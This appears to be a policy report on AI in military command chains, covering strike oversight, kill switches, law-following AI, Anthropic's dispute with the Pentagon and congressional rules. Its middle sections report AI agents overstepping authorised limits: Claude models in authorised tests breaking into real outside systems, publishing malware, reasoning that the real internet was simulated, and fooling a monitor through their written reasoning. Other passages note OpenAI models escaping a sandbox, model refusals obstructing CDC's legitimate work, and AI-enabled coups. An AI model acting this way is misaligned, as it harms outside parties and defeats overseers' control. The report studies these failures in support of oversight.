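The time spent on each approval would help interpret the results. If approvers spent a median of 15 seconds on each target, they probably did not examine the intelligence, unless they had studied the file earlier. Long times would be weaker evidence of careful review, since an officer can leave a file open while doing something else. The Senate committee's bill would require the Pentagon to keep execute orders and chat logs from its strikes on boats. A similar rule for the Iran campaign could preserve approval times and any on-screen warnings.

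The hardest figure to obtain is the error rate with and without AI. A fair comparison would require the two groups of strikes to have similar targets and investigators to look equally hard for mistakes in both. A lower error rate with AI could still mislead on its own, because the number of wrong strikes could rise even as the rate fell. If Maven halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong place but allowed a command to carry out five times as many strikes, there would be two and a half times as many wrong strikes.

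## Whether AI systems stay within the authority they are given

An officer who approves a strike after reviewing the file for an hour still depends on the person or system that carries it out to stay within the order. Armies rely on training, law and the threat of punishment to keep people within their orders. An AI agent resembles a human subordinate in some of these respects and hardly at all in others.

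| | Human subordinate | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping an order's purpose | Usually good, thanks to shared training and experience | Can often state the purpose correctly, then act against it |
| Keeping within limits | Knows many unwritten limits, and breaks some under pressure | Good where other software blocks the action, unreliable where the limit is only implied |
| Refusing an unlawful order | Has a legal duty to refuse, which many people fail to meet | Has no legal duty, so everything depends on training |
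| Being punished | Faces court-martial, dismissal or a ruined career | Faces nothing comparable, though its developer can retrain or withdraw it |
| Being recalled | Stops when an order arrives and is believed | Stops when somebody cuts off its computing, if the signal can reach it |

### Four tests that reached real systems

Some of the best evidence on whether AI systems stay within their authority comes from cybersecurity, where agents already work for many hours without close supervision. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests the company had authorised. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model is given a fictional scenario and must find secret information on a target machine. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but did not specify which systems were in scope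 or limit where the models could look.

The statement about the internet was false. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other, and the machines had a live connection, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Seven runs went wrong, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The models ran without the safeguards that block cyber attacks in the public versions, as is normal when testers want to measure what a model can do.

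Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, which shared a name with the fictional target, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and carried on. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task when the target became unreachable, and tried seven more times after that. When it could not, it broke into other people's systems. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, which is what a commander would want. But when Anthropic reran that moment many times, the model stopped in only about 5% of the reruns.

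Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It published malicious software in a public code repository, 15 outside systems installed it within an hour, and the model used what it gained to enter a real security company's database. Early in the run it had written that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It could state what its evaluators wanted about as well as a lieutenant could, but it then convinced itself that the internet was a simulation.

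In July Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models they were offline. By September it regretted having relied on Claude's statements to infer what Claude believed. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more willing to admit that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding hours of work, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

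Anthropic judged the models' conduct misaligned on two grounds. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they were reckless about harm in pursuit of the task. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the exercise. The company was assessing its own products, but it has also given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access for a separate investigation.

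### Which link failed

The first failures were human. Neither company had checked the connection, nobody was watching the runs closely enough to stop them, and the prompts set no boundary. Anthropic thought in July that clearly stating which systems were in and out of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. On a strict reading, the models did not disobey their orders, which contained a false statement of fact but no prohibition. A signed delegation record would have helped only if somebody had written the missing boundary into it.

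A human contestant would have known without being told that strangers' computers are off limits. Anthropic acknowledged that a person would probably have realised from the effort Mythos 5 had to make that this was no longer just a test. People rely on many such unstated limits when they delegate. Opus 4.7 seems to have lacked the one about strangers' computers, since it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. It would respect a limit it noticed, but it almost never checked for one.

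Two other incidents are harder to blame on a bad order. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for its own test, and the model still took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Fortune (2026) reported. People had set a boundary and enforced it with software, but the models exploited a flaw that nobody knew about. Better orders and a properly closed connection would probably have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, but they would not have been enough to prevent OpenAI's.

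### Retraining instead of punishment

A court-martial can't deter software, so developers have to rely on training, which rewards some behaviour to make it more common. Training can change every copy of the next version at once, whereas punishing one soldier only warns the others. Anthropic, for example, sets tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure. An experimental version of Mythos 5 with more alignment training of this sort had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4 for the released version.

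Before the release, Anthropic had trained a candidate with a few such tasks but rejected it, because there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy and employees found a version trained without them much more usable. Training for the second version also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, which is a drawback in a subordinate who may receive vague orders. Anthropic now considers dropping the tasks a mistake. A product decision made well before the test therefore partly explains Mythos 5's conduct. An armed force that bought such a model would not know about that decision unless the developer disclosed it.

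### Halting and recall

The incidents made an off switch politically attractive. By August 2026, members of Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. In November 2026, OpenAI described its own switch in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

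That is fast for a data centre. For missile defence it is slow, as a rough calculation shows. The distance d, in kilometres, at which a ship's radar can first see a low-flying missile depends on the heights of the radar and the missile above the water, h₁ and h₂, in metres:

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

With the radar at a height of 20 metres and the missile at 5, the radar can first detect the missile at a distance d of about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers this in 92 seconds. At 800 metres a second it takes about 35, so a halt order given at the moment of detection would take effect as the missile hit.

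A crew would want to halt the defence if the approaching object were a friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide. A halt that took 35 seconds would have left them about 25 seconds to suspect the computer was wrong and order the halt. OpenAI wasn't designing a weapon, so this is not a criticism of the company. Warship crews can already hold fire from on board, and any army that adopts AI agents for such work would need a stop control equally close to the weapon.

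Stopping the model also does not undo its earlier actions. Halting Mythos 5 a second after it published its software would have kept the model out of the security company's database, but others could still have installed the software until the repository's security system removed it. An interceptor missile in flight poses a similar problem unless it has a self-destruct command.

A severed communications link may make it impossible to recall an AI system, as it can with a soldier. The Japanese lieutenant Hiroo Onoda kept fighting in the Philippines until 1974 because he thought leaflets announcing Japan's surrender were an enemy trick. He gave up only when his former commander flew out to relieve him of duty. Mythos 5 reasoned similarly when it took signs of the real internet to be part of the staging. An AI system could dismiss a genuine recall order because it suspects deception, or obey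 a forged one because it doesn't.

During the Cold War, American nuclear bomber crews flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue, so a crew that lost radio contact would not attack. Oktenli's proposal for the Modern War Institute applies the same principle to AI weapons and would enforce it with hardware that the AI doesn't control. A drone could keep collecting sensor data or move on its own authority, but a strike that risked irreversible harm would need a person's explicit approval. The drawback is that an enemy could prevent these strikes by jamming the link. Commanders who are losing aircraft to jamming will be tempted to remove the restriction, and they may have good military reasons to do so.

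### The duty to refuse

American service members must obey lawful orders, and military law presumes that an order is lawful. The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Obeying an order is not a defense if the defendant knew the order was unlawful, or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred Vietnamese villagers. Lieutenant William Calley said he had followed his captain's orders, but a court-martial convicted him of murder. Some of his men had refused to shoot. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. Many other soldiers obeyed, so the duty to refuse is an unreliable check, but it saved some lives that day.

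The check is stronger when an order needs more people to carry it out. If each of n people would refuse with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one refuses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 5% chance of refusing an order, the chance that at least one refuses is 92% for 50 people and just under 10% for two. These figures are only illustrative, because real soldiers influence one another and a single refusal may not stop a massacre. But they suggest that an army loses much of this check when obedient software replaces 48 of the 50. Adding more copies of the software doesn't restore it, because copies of one model will probably all respond to an order the same way.

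In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought apply this reasoning to seizures of power. People trying to take or keep power illegally have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI can do their work and is loyal to one leader, that leader no longer needs their cooperation. They also warn that somebody could secretly train a loyalty into models that the whole government then uses.

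Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, makes a similar argument in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* about civil servants, who can slow down a president's instructions or quietly resist them. He recalls Harry Truman's prediction that Eisenhower would give orders in the White House and nothing would happen: "Poor Ike—it won't be a bit like the Army." Presidents usually resent this friction, but Rozenshtein suspects that it helps protect the country from tyranny and that AI could remove it.

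### Law-following AI

One proposed remedy is to build AI agents that are loyal to the people they work for only within the law. Such an agent would refuse an instruction to break core parts of constitutional or criminal law, whoever gave it. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose this for high-stakes settings, especially government, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article. Earlier writers had imagined translating statutes into computer code, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language.

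Rozenshtein lists this among the more ambitious remedies and notes that developers still have to work out how to teach a model what following the law means. For military orders, part of the difficulty is deciding whose interpretation counts. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. In September 2025 American forces struck a boat in the Caribbean, then struck it again and killed two survivors of the first attack. Officials defended the second strike as lawful, while many legal scholars called it a crime. A model would have had reason to refuse the second strike only if it followed the scholars' interpretation over that of the government's lawyers, and refusing would have meant overruling the government.

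A model that can reason its way to the false conclusion that real computers are simulated, as happened in Anthropic's tests, could presumably also conclude that an unlawful order is lawful or that the people it is targeting are actors, and teaching it more law would do little to prevent this.

### The case for a machine that doesn't judge its orders

Some people would object to law-following AI even if it worked. Voters elect a president, who commands the forces through officials answerable to the president and Congress. A machine that decides which orders to carry out takes some of that authority, and nobody elected it or the company that trained it. A soldier who refuses an order takes a personal risk, and a court later decides whether he was right, but a model faces no such risk. If every copy of the model refuses at once, the effect is closer to a general mutiny than to one soldier's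 refusal. An enemy might also trick the model into refusing a lawful order during a battle.

Refusing orders is politically sensitive even for human troops. In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress told troops that they could refuse illegal orders, and President Trump called their message seditious.

Rozenshtein rejects a version of the democratic argument in which an AI system applies the president's preferences to every decision. Such a system might look perfectly accountable, since the Supreme Court has stressed that the whole nation elects the president, but he thinks it takes the theory of presidential control to an absurd conclusion. The argument is weak for manifestly unlawful orders, since no president has authority to order a massacre and a machine that refused would not reduce his authority. It is much stronger where lawyers reasonably disagree about whether an order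 is lawful, because the machine's training would then settle a question that belongs to elected officials and courts.

Simple obedience can threaten elected leaders too. In April 1961 four French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle appealed to the troops by radio, many conscripts refused to follow the generals, and the revolt collapsed within days. Machines that obeyed whichever officer had operational control would have kept following the generals' orders.

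Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct for its models on 14 September 2026, built on the idea that "people matter more than AI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the division, called it a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, *THE Journal* reported that month. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027, Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, and Microsoft had not yet used it in training.

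The rule about failing a task addresses what went wrong in Anthropic's exercises. Ranking human control first doesn't by itself settle what a model should do when the human in control gives a criminal order, or when two humans claim control, as in Algiers.

The two positions are closer than they look, because refusing an order is different from resisting control. A drone could refuse to fire on a crowd, report the refusal to its commander and the commander's superior, and still let either of them switch it off. The commander would then have to find a person willing to shoot, which roughly restores the check that existed before. Thompson went beyond refusal and was ready to fire on his own side, and hardly anyone would want software to have that discretion. This compromise doesn't settle cases where an order's legality is disputed. It seems better to let human lawyers decide those and to have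 the machine refuse only orders that are obviously unlawful.

### Tests of obedience in unfamiliar conditions

Anthropic's ordinary pre-release checks did not reveal conduct this serious. Anthropic says it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted bounds. It has since recreated such exercises with a simulated internet. In these, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In other coding tasks, which no model could finish without probing or crossing the edge of its test environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in 0%.

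These rates probably overstate the danger, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The two newer models also did serious harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. That offers limited reassurance, because a model could also mistake a real setting for a simulated one. Soldiers learn to treat every weapon as loaded, even on exercises, because people who are sure that a rifle is empty are sometimes wrong. A military test should likewise require software to treat every setting as real, and count a broken limit as a failure even if the model had judged its surroundings to be simulated.

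Testers would need to vary one thing at a time. They could give an agent the same task with a written limit, an implied limit and a limit that makes success impossible, and see whether it stops and reports in all three cases. They could cut its communications halfway through, or have somebody without authority order it to continue. To test refusal, they could use pairs of orders that differ only in the fact that makes one criminal, such as whether the men in the water are still armed. The lawful order matters as much as the unlawful one, because an agent that refused both would be useless. Recall tests should measure the time from the halt order to the last physical effect.

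Scorers shouldn't rely on the agent's own explanation of its actions. One of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident, because it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that nothing was real. When researchers removed that reasoning and left only what Mythos 5 had received and done, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

A test with no violations is also limited evidence that an agent will stay within its authority. If an agent breaks no limit in n independent runs, testers can be 95% confident only that its true rate of violations is below about 3/n. After 150 clean runs, the rate could still be 2%, or 200 violations in 10,000 missions. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs, and the result would hold only for conditions like those in the test. Anthropic plans to add longer runs, impossible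 tasks and groups of agents to its tests, but expects them to keep missing some failures. It also warns that more capable models may recognise a test and behave better during it.

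## How AI companies and Congress affect the chain from outside

The Anthropic employees who decided how to train Mythos 5 held no military command. If the armed forces had fielded the model, their decisions would still have affected how it carried out orders, but an investigator who traced the orders upwards from a bad outcome would not have reached those employees.

### What a developer controls

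Developers can influence a military model at several points. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how Anthropic can influence Claude Gov, its model for national security users.

| Means of influence | How it works | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer rewards some behaviour before delivery, and the effects stay in the model | Anthropic trains the model, then the Pentagon and cloud providers test it |
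| Built-in refusals | The model declines a request, or separate software blocks it | The separate software only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see |
| Updates | The developer trains a new model to replace the old one | The Pentagon controls when a new model goes into use |
| Terms of use | The contract rules out certain uses | Anthropic can't enforce the terms technically or see how the Pentagon uses the model |
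| Withdrawal | The developer stops supplying the model | Anthropic can't shut down a deployed model, but could decline to supply the next one |

Once the Pentagon has the model, it controls most of these. The exception is training, which the developer has already finished.

An AI model's refusals can obstruct a legitimate user without anyone intending it. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Nobody in the agency had chosen those refusals, and Anthropic and its partners had to help remove them.

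### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

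Hegseth extended the demand to other companies on 9 January 2026, when he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, and so a threat to national security, or might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

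Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred everyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the following day, and Maven was reportedly still running Claude.

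Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

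### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The San Francisco case concerned section 3252 of Title 10, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The case in the federal appeals court in Washington concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

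Judge Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled mostly for Anthropic in August. She found the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Section 3252 deals with the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The government conceded that no statute let Hegseth forbid military contractors from dealing with the company. Lin also said the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

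The appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found that the department "had ample support" for seeing a national security risk in continued use of Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, both judges in the majority stressed how unpredictable the technology is, and one of them, Neomi Rao, called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, said at the hearing that she saw no evidence for the Pentagon's determination, the AP reported.

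The rulings can both stand because they apply different statutes, but they are hard to reconcile on the facts. In the San Francisco case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If unpredictability is enough to exclude a supplier, the Pentagon could exclude any company that sells it a large language model. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words describe different threats.

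On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic's position seems to have changed little since May, when Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the company couldn't take on new defence contracts but could keep working for other agencies.

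### Who may set the limits

The government makes its case on democratic grounds. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and on this view a company that adds its own limits takes over part of the command.

Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never tried to restrict the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". He defended the two restrictions partly on technical grounds, saying that Anthropic knew how its models failed and did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address.

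The technical argument fits military practice well. Directive 3000.09 already requires commanders to use autonomous weapons only as testing and approval allow, and a manufacturer can warn that a torpedo fails in shallow water without taking command of the submarine. But the Pentagon has its own testers, who might reach a different conclusion, and the argument would no longer apply once the model became reliable. The surveillance argument is about what the law ought to permit, and a company has no better claim to decide that than any other citizen. The company can still decline to sell, which leaves the chain of command intact if the military can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors.

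The government's best evidence of a veto is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon that it would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception to one of the restrictions. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operational decisions. Requiring a call to the company would have been a serious intrusion, because an executive would have been deciding in the middle of an operation what American forces could do. Giving outsiders that kind of decision is suspect under the law on subdelegation. A fixed ban interferes less, because commanders know about it in advance and can plan to use something else.

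The claim that Anthropic might sabotage Claude during a war is much weaker. Sharon Swingle, arguing for the Justice Department, told the appeals court in May that the company clearly could interfere with the Pentagon's use of the model, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Appeals court judges appear to be divided over Pentagon's legal dispute*. But in San Francisco, Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access a deployed model, and the government did not rebut that evidence.

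### What Memorandum 11 changes

President Trump signed Memorandum 11 in June, while both cases were pending. It requires national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations sums this up as a demand for no "kill switches".

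As far as the law permits, agency heads must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, including those on which the company is only a subcontractor. They may grant exceptions for up to a year if national security requires it. The White House wants a written report of each exception sent to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require anyone to tell Congress.

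The rule could matter a great deal for a model that runs on a company's own computers. A commander shouldn't lose a planning tool halfway through an evacuation because its supplier objects to the operation. But the rule would have changed little for Claude Gov, which Anthropic apparently couldn't switch off. Ending a contract is also a slow remedy. The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude, during which its commanders would still rely on a company it had called a threat.

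The rule does almost nothing about the effects of training, because "modify" most naturally means changing a system the government already has, and training takes place before delivery. The Pentagon can test each new model and refuse to deploy it, but its tests could miss serious misconduct, as Anthropic's own tests did with Mythos 5.

It is also unclear how the rule applies to refusals. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse orders to fire on shipwrecked sailors. On a broad reading, the company has the capability to "prevent use" of the system, so the Pentagon could not buy it. This would rule out most law-following AI. On a narrower reading, the rule covers only what a company can do after delivery, so the refusal is just a feature the buyer knew about. The narrower reading seems better, because the memorandum is about capabilities the company still holds, but a contracting officer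 might well choose the broad one to be safe.

The government could bring training closer to the chain of command by doing more of the training itself. Memorandum 11 lets agencies customise commercial models or build their own where a commercial product doesn't meet their needs. A named officer could then answer for what the model had learned to refuse. A customised model would still keep much of the original developer's training, so the officer would need to know what that training rewarded and which failures the developer had seen. A contract that required the developer to disclose this would help investigators more than a ban on kill switches would.

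### What Congress has required and proposed

When an AI company limits how the military can use its systems, people can object that nobody elected the company. Congress is elected and can impose the same limits, but so far it has mostly asked for information.

The duty to report waivers of Directive 3000.09 also applies to any directive that replaces it. The notice to the defence committees must be unclassified, although the Secretary can add a classified annex. The law, as AGORA reproduces it, also adds legal reviews to the Pentagon's existing reports on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons. However, if the Pentagon changed the directive to exempt more weapons from senior review, it would need fewer waivers and so have fewer to report. The committees should at least hear about such a change, because the Secretary must explain to them any changes to the directive.

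Senator Gallego wrote to Hegseth on 12 June about the Pentagon's plan to revise its directive on autonomous weapons, and gave him two weeks to answer six questions. He asked about targeting recommendations from decision-support software as well as about weapons, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff working on civilian harm. He also raised the possibility that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded system into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. But a single senator can't compel a reply. The department has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

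The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would go much further, by turning the directive's review process into law. The Republican majority on the committee accepted most of the text from two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would require that:

- people can supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control if it fails;
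- the system gives its controllers adequate monitoring data and keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- the Pentagon's operational test office checks that the system works against an enemy who adapts;
- the department keeps a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

These rules would make authority easier to trace, since investigators would have the target data as well as the order. Records of near misses would be especially useful, because they can reveal a fault before anyone dies. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the test office's funds by two-thirds, so the office might have more to check and far fewer people to do it. The House version tells the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but leaves it more discretion over the details.

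Senate Democrats blocked the Senate bill in mid-July because of the war in Iran, and most House Democrats opposed the House bill for the same reason when it passed on 22 July, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). The House also arranged to attach its bill to the SAVE America Act, a voter identification measure that lacked the votes to pass the Senate. The AI provisions could therefore fail because of a dispute that has nothing to do with AI.

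### The double black box

All this reporting depends on overseers understanding what they receive, which Deeks doubts in *The Double Black Box*, a 2025 book about AI and national security. The outer box is official secrecy, which keeps the public and often Congress from learning what the government does. The inner box is the AI system, whose reasoning even its users may not be able to follow. An official cleared to see a secret programme might still not find out why the software picked a certain house.

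Congressional committees still receive classified reports, and inspectors general, who investigate government agencies from within, can read secret files and question staff. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, completed a classified review of the agency's secret interrogation programme. He found that interrogators had used unauthorised methods, such as threatening a prisoner with a power drill. Officials could act on his findings years before the public saw a redacted version of the review in 2009.

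Oversight by the Pentagon's inspector general is a good way to deal with military secrecy, with some reservations. The Secretary of Defense can stop the inspector general from investigating sensitive operational plans, although Congress must be told. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. Companies sometimes bring secret information to light as well. Much of what the public knows about the military's terms for Claude comes from Anthropic's lawsuit, in which the government publicly filed its whole administrative record. Fewer companies may bring such information to light if they expect retaliation. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic warned that the D.C. Circuit's ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense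 Supply Risk Ban*.

The inner box is harder to examine. Helgerson could ask an interrogator why he had picked up the drill. An inspector can also ask a model for its reasons, but the answer may be misleading, as Mythos 5's written reasoning was to the software monitoring it. The records of targeting "logic" in the Senate bill would have the same weakness if they contained only the model's explanations.

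Inspectors would learn more by experimenting on the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. An inspector general with a copy of the model and the saved inputs behind a strike recommendation could correct the age of a satellite image, for example, then rerun the model and check whether it still picked the same building. The work could stay classified, but the inspector general would need engineers who can do it and a rule requiring the Pentagon to keep each version of a model after replacing it.
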